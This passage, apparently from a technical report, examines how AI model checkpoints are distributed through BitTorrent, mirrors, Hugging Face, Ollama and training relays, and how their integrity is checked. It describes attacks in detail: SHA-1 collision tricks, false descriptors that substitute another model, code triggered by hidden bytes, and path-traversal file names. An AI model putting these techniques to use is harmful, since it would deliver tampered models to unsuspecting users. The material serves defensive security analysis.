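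The two programs still had different SHA-1 digests as whole files. BitTorrent starts a new hash computation at each piece, so an attacker can place a published collision at the start of any piece. In a whole-file computation, the hash state at that point depends on all the earlier data, so the collision no longer works. The demonstration's author therefore recommended comparing whole-file digests but had little hope that torrent sites would publish any, according to the text reproduced in *BitErrant attack* (2017). The same text describes the attack as not serious, "at least not right now", and Grooten calls it "pretty theoretical".

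SHA-1 collisions in BitTorrent have become easier to try. Kevin Hearn, who develops the BitTorrent program Tixati, published two small scripts with *BitTorrent SHA-1 Collision Demo* (2025). A version 1 torrent made from either script has the same infohash. Each script computes a SHA-512 digest of part of itself to determine which message to print. One prints "Everything is fine!" and the other prints a warning that it is the poisoned version.

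An attacker could use the method on a checkpoint that comes with its own Python code. The two versions would differ in a few bytes that the model never uses, and the code would read those bytes and do something harmful only if they had a certain value. Testers would receive the harmless version and approve the torrent. Later the attacker would start sending the other version, perhaps only to chosen targets, a possibility that a user raised in a GitHub discussion about adding version 2 to a BitTorrent program. Both versions would pass the piece check, but the victim would have to get the altered piece from the attacker, which is less likely in a large swarm with many harmless copies.

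All this requires the attacker to prepare both versions before the torrent exists. A hostile peer in the swarm of an honestly made torrent still needs a second preimage. Hearn (2025), in *SHA-1 Problems In BitTorrent*, therefore calls a torrent from an honest creator "still quite secure". For the example file, a second preimage takes about 2^129 operations, compared with about 2^61 for Leurent and Peyrin's plain collision. At the prices Leurent and Peyrin paid for graphics cards, the second preimage would cost more than 10^24 dollars.

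A chosen-prefix collision in the info dictionary would be worse than BitErrant. In principle, a dishonest author could write two info dictionaries that list the pieces of two different models, then add a field of meaningless bytes to each so that both have the same infohash. Programs ignore fields they don't recognise, so one version 1 magnet link could lead to either model. This looks affordable at US$45,000, but according to a user in *Submit BEP proposals for BitTorrent v3 and v3.1 protocols*, a thread on Tixati's forum, libtorrent's developer has said that there are no known cases of clashing infohashes in public torrents.

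With SHA-256, no practical method of finding collisions is known, so an author can't prepare either trick.

### Hybrid torrents

The same files have different infohashes in the two versions, so version 1 and version 2 users form separate swarms. A publisher can reach both swarms with a hybrid torrent, whose info dictionary contains the SHA-1 piece digests as well as the SHA-256 roots. A program that supports both versions can join both swarms and save the data from each to the same files. Version 2 starts every file at a piece boundary, so a hybrid with several files needs padding files to give version 1 the same layout.

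A dishonest author could also make a hybrid torrent whose SHA-1 digests describe one model and whose SHA-256 roots describe another. Cohen's specification therefore requires programs that use both swarms to compare the file names, their order and their alignment before they start. The digests alone don't show whether they describe the same data, so a program must also check each piece in both formats during the download. If it finds a mismatch, it may stop or continue with only one format.

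The double check also defeats BitErrant, because the substituted piece would match the SHA-1 digest but not the SHA-256 one. However, it protects only people whose programs perform it. A program that supports only version 1 would accept either piece and would not detect that the SHA-256 roots described another model.

### Twenty-byte infohashes

A SHA-256 infohash is 32 bytes long, but trackers, the distributed hash table and the peer handshake have room for only 20, so version 2 clients send just the first 20 bytes there. A version 2 magnet link carries the full digest after the prefix `urn:btmh:1220`, in which 12 is the code for SHA-256 and 20 is the digest's length, 32 bytes, in hexadecimal.

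Truncation reduces the collision resistance of the infohash from 128 bits to 80. The hypothetical machine described earlier, which computes 10^21 digests a second, would find a collision in the truncated infohash in about 20 minutes. Finding a second preimage would still take about 2^160 attempts.

Shortening the infohash to its first 20 bytes does no harm as long as the program uses those bytes only to find peers. If two info dictionaries shared the same first 20 bytes, their users would end up in the same swarm, but a program with the full infohash would reject the wrong dictionary. A publisher who posts an infohash for others to check should therefore post all 64 hexadecimal characters.

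### Slow adoption

libtorrent added version 2 in 2020, and the program BiglyBT was the first to offer it to users, as TorrentFreak's *BiglyBT is the First Torrent Client to Support the BitTorrent V2 Spec* reported. Other programs took much longer. qBittorrent, which uses libtorrent, moved its standard edition back to the older libtorrent 1.2 in 2022. Its developers cited "user demand and perceived performance issues" in a notice that Arch Linux's *Consider defaulting to a libtorrent 1.2 release instead of 2.0* quotes. Transmission 4.0 could download version 2 and hybrid torrents but not create them, according to It's FOSS.

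Publishers had little reason to adopt version 2 before others did. In a GitHub discussion of the delay, one user complained that not even Linux projects were making version 2 torrents, and another replied that some avoided hybrid torrents because Transmission couldn't open them at the time. Some private torrent sites accept only version 1, according to users of Tixati's forum.

According to Releasebot's *qBittorrent Release Notes* (2026), qBittorrent 5.3.0 made the libtorrent 2.1 series its default again in October 2026, though it still offers an edition based on libtorrent 1.2 for people who upload many torrents. More downloaders can now use BitTorrent version 2, but they won't benefit until publishers make torrents in that format.

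### Tixati's alternative

Hearn thinks version 2 is too complicated and has proposed a different way to deal with SHA-1. The complaint comes from experience, since Tixati gained full support for version 2 in August 2022, and its release notes describe a major rewrite of the program's core (Tixati, 2022). Tixati's *BitTorrent Protocol Version 3.0* (2026), a draft dated 4 January, criticizes BEP 52, the version 2 specification, for making developers abandon the simple list of piece digests, for using padding files that add a lot of overhead to torrents with many small files, and for requiring a program that handles a hybrid to keep two swarms in step.

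Hearn's version 3 (2025, *Protocol Version 3*) keeps the SHA-1 list and adds a second list of SHA-2 or SHA-3 digests to the info dictionary. Older programs ignore the second list, so everyone stays in one swarm. The publisher also has to include a proof of work, a number found by trial and error that gives a hash beginning with at least 20 zero bits. Finding the number takes the publisher less than a second, and the requirement is meant to stop an attacker from making two info dictionaries with the same infohash.

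To save space, version 3 lets publishers shorten each additional digest to as little as 32 bits, which would add only 33 kB for the example file. Hearn is wrong to claim that even this makes a collision "very impractical". Two colliding versions still have equal SHA-1 digests when the same data is added to the end of both, so an author can take a published collision and try different endings until the extra 32 bits also match. That takes about four billion attempts, which an ordinary desktop computer could make in a few hours. Full 256-bit digests would prevent this attack.

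*Protocol Version 3.1* (Hearn, 2025), a further draft, drops SHA-1 and uses only full-length SHA-2 or SHA-3 piece digests. It also has clients hash the infohash a second time before sending it to trackers and other peers, so that strangers who collect infohashes from the distributed hash table can't use them to join the swarm. Older programs can't open torrents in this format.

The case for BEP 52 appears in *Add support for BitTorrent Protocol Version 3 and 3.1*, a discussion on the forum for the program BitComet. One participant calls version 3 "protocol bloat" that prolongs the use of a broken hash function, and warns that programs that shorten digests differently may be incompatible. Another replies that hybrid torrents split the swarm, and that version 3 works with existing sites because it has a single old-style infohash.

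The argument for BEP 52 is stronger for large checkpoints. Both of Hearn's versions assign one digest to each piece, so the downloader must still discard a whole piece when one block is bad, and the sender of that block is still hard to identify. Padding matters little at this scale, because with 16 MiB pieces the 118 files of Kimi K3 would need at most 2 GB of it in a 1.56 TB download. Only hybrid torrents need padding files.

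Tixati has supported both drafts since November 2025, according to release notes that provil reproduced in *Tixati's new BitTorrent protocol & I2P improvements*. Users asked the developers of libtorrent, qBittorrent, BiglyBT and Tribler to support them too. Judging by the thread on Tixati's forum, none had by September 2026, though one participant was writing an independent implementation. Several users there criticized Hearn for not submitting the drafts to BitTorrent's official series of specifications, and for calling them version 3 when they mostly extend version 1.

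## Checking model checkpoints fetched from mirrors and peers

Even without BitTorrent, a program can check the pieces of a file from a web mirror, a company network or a volunteer's server if it has a trusted list of digests. BitTorrent programs check every piece automatically, but many other download tools do only some of the checking and leave the rest to the user.

### The procedure

In the steps below, "chunk" means any unit of data with its own digest, whether a whole file, a BitTorrent piece or a 16 KiB block.

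1. Get the root digest from the publisher, through a channel that the mirror and the peers don't control.
2. Download the descriptor from any source and hash it. Stop if the result differs from the root digest.
3. Reject the descriptor if two entries have the same name, or if a name points outside the download folder.
4. Download the chunks from any source, and cut off a source that sends more than the listed size.
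5. Hash each chunk before any other program can read it. Delete a chunk that fails and fetch it from another source.
6. Compare the finished folder with the descriptor. Every listed file should be there, and no others.
7. Hash the files again when loading the model.

Users need to trust only the source of the hash. For a checkpoint like Kimi K3, a user would need to get a 64-character hash from the publisher and could then download the 1.56 TB of data from anyone.

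The third step catches accidents as well as attacks, since two names that differ only in capitalization refer to the same file on most Windows and Mac disks. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, once turned digests from a descriptor into file names without checking that they were digests.

Software can also get the fifth step wrong. The download tool curl once supported Metalink, a format that lists a file's mirrors and digests. In July 2021 curl's developers disclosed that when a file failed the check, curl printed a message but left the file on the disk, where a script could still use it. They removed Metalink support instead of fixing it.

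### Which files the descriptor must cover

A descriptor needs to list the small files along with the weights and include one root digest that covers the whole list. Otherwise a mirror could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another. Each file would be genuine, but the tokenizer would give the model the wrong token IDs. The OpenSSF Model Signing format avoids this by listing the digests of all the model's files in one manifest. As NVIDIA describes it, software can then verify the weights, configuration and tokenizer "together as a unit".

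The descriptor needs to list file names as well as digests. Some publishers put two chat templates in the same folder, one for ordinary conversation and one for using tools. If the descriptor listed only digests, a mirror could swap the two templates and every file would still pass verification.

An added file can be as harmful as an altered one. If there is a file called `chat_template.jinja`, Hugging Face's Transformers, the standard library for loading models, uses it instead of any template in the tokenizer's settings. A mirror could therefore change the text of every conversation by adding that file, without altering any file on the list.

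Missing files can also go unnoticed. Transformers stops with an error if a weight shard is missing, but if the checkpoint's default settings for generating text are missing, it uses the library's own.

Some checkpoints also refer to code that isn't in the folder. A configuration file can name a Python file in a different Hugging Face repository, and Transformers will download and run it if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`. The descriptor covers only the reference, so the code's owner can change the code later without causing the check to fail. Users can avoid running changed code by specifying an exact version with the `code_revision` setting, or by copying the code into the checkpoint before computing the digests.

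### Checking again when the model loads

A server may download a model once and load it hundreds of times over the following months, during which a failing disk, another user or an intruder could change the files. This gap between checking and use is known as a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, point out that it remains even if the files are checked at loading, because the processor usually hashes the weights before sending them to a graphics card (GPU), and an attacker with access to the connection or the card's memory could still alter them.

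It is easy to leave this gap by accident. The paper's sample code for PyTorch, a machine learning framework, opens the model file, hashes it, and then has PyTorch open the file again by name. Someone who could write to the disk could replace the file between the two reads. The sample also marks the file as verified without comparing its hash with anything, unless the caller supplies keys for checking signatures.

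A safer program reads each shard into memory once, hashes that copy and loads the weights from the same copy. For Kimi K3 this takes about 17 GB of memory at a time. Alternatively, Linux offers fs-verity, which makes a file read-only and stores a hash tree for it. Linux then checks each block against the tree whenever it reads the block from disk, so a program that needs only part of a file doesn't have to hash all of it.

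Neither method protects weights that are already on the GPU. Spoczynski and Melara propose hashing them there, inside a protected area that covers both the processor and the GPU. They say tamper-proof checking of this kind requires Intel hardware that was not yet available when they wrote.

### Five ways of distributing models

Existing systems differ in what unit they hash, where they get the root digest, and when they check the data. The table compares Hugging Face's ordinary file digests and its newer Xet storage system with Ollama, Metalink, and the peer-to-peer system Dragonfly.

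| System | Unit with its own digest | Source of the root digest | Time of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face files | Whole file | Commit ID, from the hub | After download, if the user asks for it |
| Xet | Chunk of about 64 KiB | File hash, from the hub | During or after reassembly |
| Ollama | Layer, usually a whole file | Manifest, from Ollama's server | After download, before the model appears in the user's list |
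| Metalink | Whole file, and optionally pieces | The Metalink file | During download |
| Dragonfly | Piece, with a simple checksum | None for pieces; the user can supply a file digest | As each piece arrives, and at the end |

#### Hugging Face's commits

Hugging Face keeps each model in a repository managed by Git, a program that records versions of a set of files. Each version, or commit, has an ID of 40 hexadecimal characters, which is the SHA-1 digest of a short record. That record contains the digest of a folder listing, and the listing contains the name and digest of each file. A single commit ID therefore identifies the exact contents of the whole checkpoint and can serve as its root digest.

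For large files, Git stores a small pointer in place of the data. For example, the pointer in Kefpull's commit *reupload original .torrent for the file (please seed)* has three lines, which give the pointer format's version, a SHA-256 digest and the file's size of 60,573 bytes. The file is a zipped .torrent, which Kefpull uploaded so that people who don't use Hugging Face could get the model from peers.

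The weights have SHA-256 digests, while small text files such as templates and Python code usually have only Git's SHA-1 digests. As in version 1 of BitTorrent, only a dishonest publisher could exploit SHA-1's vulnerability to collisions, and current versions of Git detect and reject the known kinds of collision.

Because the pointers are small, anyone can collect digests without downloading the models. SHA-Index, a community project, does this across the hub to trace where weights came from. With such an index, someone with an unlabelled file could hash it and look up which repositories contain the same weights.

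Many scripts download the version called "main", which always refers to the newest commit. If the publisher uploads a new version while a script is downloading the files one at a time, the user can end up with shards from two versions. An answer in the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* explains that `snapshot_download`, Hugging Face's function for downloading a complete repository, looks up the commit behind the name once and takes every file from that commit. The function for single files doesn't necessarily do so. Specifying the commit ID avoids the problem with either function.

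Hugging Face's software does not rebuild the chain of digests from the commit ID. For an ordinary web download, it has traditionally checked only the file's length. A separate command, `hf cache verify`, hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the digests on the hub. By default it only warns about missing or additional files, but users can make it treat them as errors.

The verification command is less useful with a mirror that imitates the hub. The storage service Hippius advertises that existing scripts will work with its hub if users change one setting, `HF_ENDPOINT`. That setting also determines where the software looks up commits and digests, so a dishonest mirror could supply an altered model with matching digests, and the command would report no problem. To check files from such a mirror, users need to get the digests from Hugging Face.

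#### Xet's chunks

Hugging Face now stores large files in Xet, which cuts them into chunks averaging 64 KiB. The content determines where each cut falls, so inserting a few bytes near the start of a file changes only the chunks around the insertion. Xet can then store the unchanged parts of successive versions only once. With BitTorrent's fixed-size pieces, an insertion shifts all the data after it and changes every later digest.

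As *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* (2026) explains, Xet packs the compressed chunks into larger containers called xorbs. To download a file, a program first gets a plan from the server, which lists the xorbs, the chunks to take from each, and their byte positions. It downloads these byte ranges, decompresses the chunks and joins them. It can then hash each chunk, combine the hashes in a kind of hash tree, and compare the root with the file's expected hash.

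The plan identifies chunks by their position in a xorb and doesn't list their digests. With only the plan and the file's hash, a program can tell that something is wrong once it has all the chunks, but it needs the chunks' digests to tell which one is bad.

Xet computes its file hash from a hash tree with BLAKE3, so it differs from the SHA-256 digest in the Git pointer. The 40-character commit ID covers the pointer but not the Xet hash, so a user who starts from a trusted commit ID must still check the finished file against the pointer's SHA-256 digest.

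#### Ollama's manifests

Ollama borrows its model format from software containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run. A manifest lists the model's parts, called layers, with the SHA-256 digest and size of each. One layer contains the weights, and others contain the chat template, the settings and the licence. Models with the same template can share one copy of that layer.

When a user requests a model by name, Ollama's server returns the manifest. The program downloads the layers, hashes the new ones and deletes any that don't match the manifest, and only then adds the model to the user's list. The 2024 and 2025 versions did not hash layers already on the disk, so requesting the model again would not reveal a file that had changed since the first download.

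The digest of the manifest could serve as a root digest, but users normally request a model by name and accept whatever manifest the server sends. Ollama's list of installed models shows an ID for each one, but this is only the first 12 characters of the manifest's digest, too few to rule out a forgery. An attacker with a single modern graphics card could find a different manifest with the same 12 characters within a day, in about 2^48 attempts.

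#### Metalink and Dragonfly

Metalink is the closest equivalent of a .torrent file for ordinary web mirrors. The internet standard RFC 5854 defined its current form in 2010. For each file, a Metalink document gives a name, a size, one or more digests and a list of mirrors in order of preference. It can also list digests for pieces of equal length. A program such as aria2 can then download pieces from several mirrors at once and fetch again only those whose digests don't match.

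For the 140 GB example file with 16 MiB pieces, the list of SHA-256 digests would take about 640 kB. Unlike a .torrent file, a Metalink document has no standard root digest. The publisher can include a signature for each file the document describes, but the standard places the signature inside the document, so the user still has to know whose key to accept.

Dragonfly is designed for machines that belong to one organisation. In the process the CNCF post describes, the program asks the hub for the file's length, then streams the data through the peer network. A machine can pass on a piece as soon as it has it, before the first machine has finished the file. Dragonfly's client gives each piece a CRC-32 checksum, which catches accidental errors well but doesn't protect against an attacker, who can easily construct different data with the same checksum.

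If the first machine receives a substituted model, the checksums will match the substituted data, and the other 199 machines in the post's example will accept it. Dragonfly's download command has a `--digest` option that compares the finished file with a SHA-256 digest that the user supplies. The command can also request a particular version from Hugging Face. The post's examples use both a commit ID and the label "v2.0", but only the commit ID is safe, because a publisher can move a label to different files.

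### Model torrents in 2026

Several services started offering AI models as torrents in 2026, partly because users worried about relying on Hugging Face alone. All of them get piece checking from BitTorrent, so they differ mainly in how a user can tell that a torrent contains the model it names.

The best evidence concerns LibreAGI, a members-only site that tries to preserve models that might disappear. *LibreAGI* (2026), a post on the Korean PyTorch forum, examined the site's public catalogue of 33 torrents, about 936 GB in total. For every torrent, the infohash, file sizes and digests matched the original commit on Hugging Face. The catalogue also had a valid signature, but the key for checking it came from the same site. Someone who took over the site could replace both the signed catalogue and the key, so the post recommends saving the key now.

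This comparison was possible because all the original repositories were still online on 1 December 2026. When a publisher deletes a repository, its pointers are deleted too, and the archive's catalogue may be the only remaining record of the digests. Such an archive would be easier to trust if other people kept copies of the digests while the originals still existed.

llama.garden lets anyone publish a listing. According to the form on llama.garden, the site sends listings to Nostr, a network of servers that pass on signed messages. Anyone can create a Nostr key, so the signatures don't connect a listing with the model's publisher. The site does require about ten seconds of computation from users who report that a torrent has no sources, but this is to prevent spam.

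Daily News' *Torrenting emerges as a legal, decentralized alternative for downloading AI models* describes llama.garden's torrents as version 1, with Hugging Face as a web seed. Daily News' *Llama.garden Introduces BitTorrent and Web Seeds for Decentralized LLM Distribution* adds that each torrent is tied to a specific Hugging Face commit. Version 1 torrents hash pieces with SHA-1, while Hugging Face's pointers contain SHA-256 digests of whole files, so a user can't confirm the connection by comparing the torrent's hashes with the pointers. The user has to finish the download, hash each file with SHA-256 and compare the results with the pointers. This check works for a torrent from any source, as long as the original repository exists.

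Hugging Bay's *Find And Download Open AI* offers files with SHA-256 digests. Since both come from the same site, the digests can reveal a damaged download but not a dishonest or hacked site. Daily News calls Hugging Bay a "verified registry", but the site's own description for AI agents lists "verification state" as unknown. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises "checksum-verified magnet links". BitTorrent programs check the data from any magnet link against its infohash, so a user would also need to know what Pirate Face compared the files with before it made the link.

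Most of these services could make comparison easier by switching to a newer torrent format. *Weightless*, open-source software for running a tracker and a model registry, creates hybrid torrents. The SHA-256 roots in the newer format would still not match Hugging Face's whole-file digests, but anyone with the original files could rebuild the torrent from them and compare infohashes.

### Checkpoints sent out during training

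A released checkpoint may stay the same for years, but some kinds of training produce a new checkpoint every few minutes, and many machines need to get it before it goes out of date.

In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model with help from volunteers' computers around the world. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training reinforces what led to good answers. The volunteers' machines, called inference workers, ran the model and sent back its answers. A central group of machines used the answers to update the weights, then sent a new checkpoint to the workers through relay servers.

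The training machines split each checkpoint into shards, and workers could start downloading before the last shard had reached the relays. Workers picked relays at random, with the odds weighted towards those that had been fast and reliable. After joining the shards, a worker computed one SHA-256 digest of the whole checkpoint and compared it with a reference digest from the training machines. If the two differed, the worker discarded the checkpoint and waited for the next one. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against retrying because a second download would probably finish too late to be useful.

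The checkpoint was 62 GB, and according to later work on the same problem, sending it to the workers took an average of 14 minutes. A single bad shard therefore wasted 14 minutes of downloading and the chance to use that version. If each shard had been 1 GB and had its own digest, the worker could have identified the relay that sent a bad shard and replaced the shard in about 14 seconds at the same speed.

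Jaghouar and colleagues acknowledge that checking each shard would have let workers download weights from other workers without having to trust them. They decided against such sharing because it would have added complexity and revealed workers' internet addresses to each other, which a malicious participant could have used to attack them or knock them offline. These are good reasons not to let workers exchange weights directly, but shard digests would have been just as useful with relays.

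The reference digest travelled through the same relays as the weights, so a relay that altered the weights could also have altered the digest to match. One dishonest relay could not easily have passed off a different model, because a worker usually took shards from several relays and the honest shards would not have matched the false digest. Someone who controlled all the relays could have done it easily, so the design depends on the relays being trusted, as Jaghouar and colleagues describe them.

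The project also had to detect workers who used the wrong model on purpose. A digest can't reveal this, because a worker can download and hash the right checkpoint and then run a smaller model. Each worker therefore had to send a compact record of the model's internal values at every 32nd step of its answer. A trusted machine ran the correct model over the finished answer, which is up to 100 times as fast as generating it, and compared the values. This method, called TOPLOC, tolerates the small differences between types of GPU but detects a changed or compressed model. Producing the records slowed the workers by about 1%.

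In 2025 the company behind the project, Prime Intellect, trained the next model, INTELLECT-3, on a single cluster of 512 GPUs, so the weights did not have to pass through strangers' machines. Other developers still work with volunteers.

### Sending only the weights that changed

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) found that about 99% of the weights workers receive don't change from one step of distributed reinforcement learning to the next. The training machines keep 32-bit weights, but the workers use a 16-bit format, BF16, which can't represent a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. At a typical setting, one step changes a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.01 has to change by about 0.00004 before its 16-bit value changes, which takes around 13 steps in the same direction.

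Their system, PULSESync, therefore sends only the positions and new values of the weights that changed. For a model with 7 billion parameters, an update averaged 108 MB instead of 14 GB. PULSESync sends the new values rather than their differences from the old ones because adding differences would introduce rounding errors. Even a tiny error would change the weights' digest, so a hash check works only if the weights are copied exactly.

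Each update has two kinds of digest. A manifest, signed with the training machine's key, lists the SHA-256 digest of every file. If workers have the right public key, this lets them detect changes by the company that stores the files and removes INTELLECT-2's dependence on trusted relays. The update also includes a digest of the complete weights expected after the worker applies it. A worker that missed an earlier update could apply a genuine file to the wrong weights, which this digest would catch but the file digests would not.

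If the final digest doesn't match, the worker discards its weights and starts again from a full checkpoint, which the training machine publishes every 50 updates. It then applies the later updates in order, checking the digest after each one. In live tests over the public internet, every update passed in all six training runs on mathematics and programming problems.

Miahi and Belilovsky report that a normal update takes 3.9 seconds on a 400 Mbit/s connection, compared with 281 seconds for a full checkpoint. The 3.9 seconds include 0.8 seconds for hashing the 14 GB of weights, a rate of 17.5 GB per second. That is about nine times the SHA-256 speed of one processor core, and the work can't be divided among cores because the paper defines the digest as a single SHA-256 computation over all the weights in order. At a more realistic 2 GB per second, hashing would take 7 seconds and the whole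 update about 10. This would still be a large improvement, but hashing would take up most of the time.

The system uses a method similar to TOPLOC to find out which checkpoint a worker used. For each token, or unit of text, the worker selects the 32 largest of the model's internal values, rounds them and condenses them into a four-byte code. Other machines, called validators, run the correct checkpoint and compare the results, allowing for some differences in hardware. Miahi and Belilovsky put the check's security at about 148 bits. Each code has only 32 bits, so the figure must refer to the codes of several tokens together.

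### The cost of hashing

Hashing speed depends mainly on the hash function and the processor. Without special instructions, one core of a server processor computes SHA-256 at roughly 0.5 GB per second. Many newer processors have instructions for SHA-256 that raise this to about 2 GB per second. BLAKE3, a hash function from 2020 with a built-in tree structure, reached about 7 GB per second on one core in its designers' measurements. At these speeds, hashing takes:

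| Data | SHA-256, 0.5 GB/s | SHA-256, 2 GB/s | BLAKE3, 7 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 140 GB example file | 4.7 minutes | 70 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Kimi K3, 1.56 TB | 52 minutes | 13 minutes | 3.7 minutes |
| 10,000 models of 50 GB | 278 hours | 69 hours | 20 hours |

Hashing adds little time to a single download. Kimi K3 takes three and a half hours to arrive over a one-gigabit connection, and a program can hash each part while it waits for the next. The delay is more noticeable if the program repeats the check every time it loads the model, but the checkpoint's 96 shards have separate digests, so eight cores could hash them in parallel in under two minutes at 2 GB per second each. A fast solid-state disk, which reads about 7 GB per second, would need almost four minutes just to read the data.

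The last row of the table comes from Spoczynski and Melara's example of a company with 10,000 variants of its models. They estimate that checking them all with SHA-256 would take 50 to 100 hours, which corresponds to 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second. Elsewhere they say that a 100 GB model can take several minutes, which implies a much slower processor. The 50-to-100-hour estimate assumes that one core hashes the models one after another. Since the models are separate, 20 cores could finish in 2.5 to 5 hours if the disks could read the data fast enough.

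Their remedy has two parts. The first is to hash on GPUs, which have thousands of small processing units and much faster memory. An ordinary SHA-256 digest of one file can't benefit much, because each step needs the result of the previous one. Their software therefore divides a large model into chunks, hashes the chunks separately and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. The publisher would have to provide the root of the same tree.

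Spoczynski and Melara say that this can reduce the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds. They also give a figure of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, but that could apply only to data already in the GPU's memory. By their figures, the connection between the processor and the GPU carries 32 GB per second, so moving one gigabyte takes about 31 milliseconds and moving 100 GB takes at least three seconds. If the model comes from a disk at 7 GB per second, reading it takes about 14 seconds, however fast the GPU hashes.

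The second part of the remedy is to avoid hashing the same data twice. Many of the 10,000 variants would be lightly modified copies of a few base models. If the company stores each distinct chunk once under its digest, it can check that chunk once for all the variants that use it. If 90% of the data were shared, the 500 TB would shrink to little more than 50 TB, which one core could hash in about seven hours at 2 GB per second. The saving is smaller for variants whose training changed weights throughout the model, because a single changed weight gives its whole chunk a new digest.

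## What happens when the descriptor is false

Piece checking compares a download with its descriptor. If an attacker wrote the descriptor, every piece passes the check, and the attacker does not need a weakness in the hash function or much computing power.

### Why every piece passes

Call the publisher's checkpoint M and its descriptor D. An attacker who wants a victim to install a different checkpoint, M′, works in the same way as an honest publisher:

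1. The attacker splits M′ into pieces and hashes each one.
2. The attacker lists the digests in a descriptor, D′, and gets the victim to use D′ instead of D.
3. The victim's program receives piece i of M′, hashes it and compares the result with entry i of D′. That entry is the hash of piece i of M′, so the two are equal.

The third step holds for every piece, whatever the hash function or piece size, so moving from SHA-1 to SHA-256, or from 16 MiB pieces to 16 KiB blocks, doesn't change the result. The attacker needs no collision or second preimage because nothing in M′ has to match a digest from D. In version 2, the attacker builds the hash tree from M′, so its root matches too.

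A more sophisticated check on the same information would also fail, because the victim's program has only D′ and the data. Both would be the same if another developer had openly released M′ as their own model, with D′ as its true descriptor. Any rule that rejected the download in one case would also reject it in the other. To tell the cases apart, the program needs information about where D′ came from, which it cannot compute from D′.

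For the 140 GB example file, finding a changed piece that still matches the descriptor D takes about 2^129 hash operations. Writing a false descriptor, D′, takes one pass over the file, or 70 seconds at 2 GB per second.

The two descriptors can look almost identical. If M′ has the same structure and number format as M, its file can have the same name and length. Both info dictionaries are then 166,990 bytes long and differ only in the digests. If the attacker changes a single weight, 8,344 of the 8,345 digests stay the same.

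### The victim joins a different swarm

Changing even one digest in the info dictionary gives D′ a different infohash, unless a dishonest author prepared both descriptors together using a SHA-1 collision. The victim's program therefore requests peers from the tracker under the attacker's infohash. If it contacted a peer from the genuine swarm, the two would disconnect as soon as they exchanged infohashes, as Cohen specifies.

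Honest peers therefore never learn that the victim exists. Even if they did, the standard protocol has no message for sending a warning.

The victim connects only to the attacker's peers and other victims. Each victim who completes a piece checks it against D′ and then uploads it to others, so M′ spreads as efficiently as a genuine model would. A large swarm should not reassure the victim, because the attacker can run a tracker that reports any number of peers, or can run many real peers, as Zhang and colleagues did in their attack.

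To discover the swap, the victim has to compare the infohash with one from a source the attacker doesn't control. The comparison needs to cover every character, because an attacker can add a meaningless field to D′ and vary it until the first eight hexadecimal characters match those of D. This takes about four billion attempts, or a few seconds on a modern graphics card.

Two honest people can make torrents of the same file with different infohashes, since the infohash changes if one of them picks another piece length or renames the file. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that anyone cheated. The file roots in version 2 avoid this problem, because two torrents that list the same root and length for `model.safetensors` contain the same weights.

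Version 1 has no file roots, but someone with a good copy of the model can still test a suspicious torrent by using a BitTorrent program to check that copy against the torrent's piece digests. If the attacker had changed one weight, the program would find 8,344 pieces complete and one missing. The tester should use a duplicate of the good copy, because the program will next try to download the "missing" piece and overwrite the genuine data with the attacker's.

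Magnet links leave the user less to protect. The program checks the info dictionary against the infohash in the link, so an attacker can't pass D′ to a user who has the genuine link. If the link gives a web address for the .torrent file and the file there has the wrong infohash, *BitTorrent Magnet-URI Webseeding* requires the program to discard the file silently, so the user is safe but never finds out about the tampering. An attacker has to replace the link itself, which can be as short as 60 characters on a web page.

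### Fields that the infohash does not cover

Someone can also alter a genuine descriptor without changing its info dictionary. The infohash then stays the same, so comparing it with the publisher's does not detect the alteration. Tixati's guide to .torrent files warns that any program saving the file can set the other fields, including the tracker addresses, web seed addresses and a comment, to any value.

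If the tracker address is false, the downloader still gets the right weights, because the piece digests are inside the info dictionary. The greater harm is to privacy. The attacker can see the internet address of everyone who asks the tracker about the model, which could reveal, for example, that a company is preparing to use the model. The tracker can also return no peers, or only peers that send false blocks. The download then depends on other ways of finding peers, such as the distributed hash table.

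A false web seed can collect downloaders' IP addresses in the same way. An attacker can also list the address of a machine on the downloader's network as a web seed, so that the BitTorrent program sends a request to it from inside the firewall. libtorrent restricts such requests by default.

The comment can mislead people directly. Anyone can add the comment "Official release, checked by the publisher" to a torrent and pass it on. A program may display this text next to the infohash, although the infohash does not cover it. The display name in a magnet link is just as easy to change, and some programs show it until the info dictionary arrives.

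### File names that attack the downloader's computer

A descriptor also tells the program where to write each file. In a file path, `..` means the folder above the current one. Suppose a program saves downloads in `/home/ana/models` and a malicious descriptor lists a file called `../.bashrc`. If the program doesn't check the path, it would write to `/home/ana/.bashrc`, a file of commands that many Linux systems run each time Ana opens a terminal.

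Some of the damage can happen before the program checks any data, because programs that reserve disk space create the files before the first piece arrives. The piece check doesn't prevent the rest of the attack, because the attacker also chose the digests.

Cohen's version 2 specification requires programs to deal with path components that consist of `.` or `..`, and to do so after decoding the name. Some text decoders accept a dot that takes up two bytes instead of one, an invalid form known as an overlong encoding. A filter that looks for ordinary dots before decoding would miss it.

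*CVE-2026-57079*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), describes a flaw in Net::BitTorrent, a Perl library. Versions before 2.1.0 checked the paths in .torrent files but not those in the info dictionaries the library got from peers when using magnet links. The entry notes that "content verification passes", because the attacker supplies both the digests and the data. However, if the library checks the dictionary against the infohash, a hostile peer can't use the flaw against someone with an honest magnet link, so the attacker has to provide the link as well.

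Ollama had a similar flaw, CVE-2024-37032, because it used digests as file names without checking them first. A hostile server could put a path containing `..` where a digest belonged, and Ollama would write data to that path. On some installations, the attacker could then run commands on the computer. Ollama's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.1.34 in May 2024.

### A compromised website

To substitute a whole model, an attacker still has to get D′ to the victim. Attackers and researchers have found several ways to do this with other downloads, and the same methods would work for model torrents.

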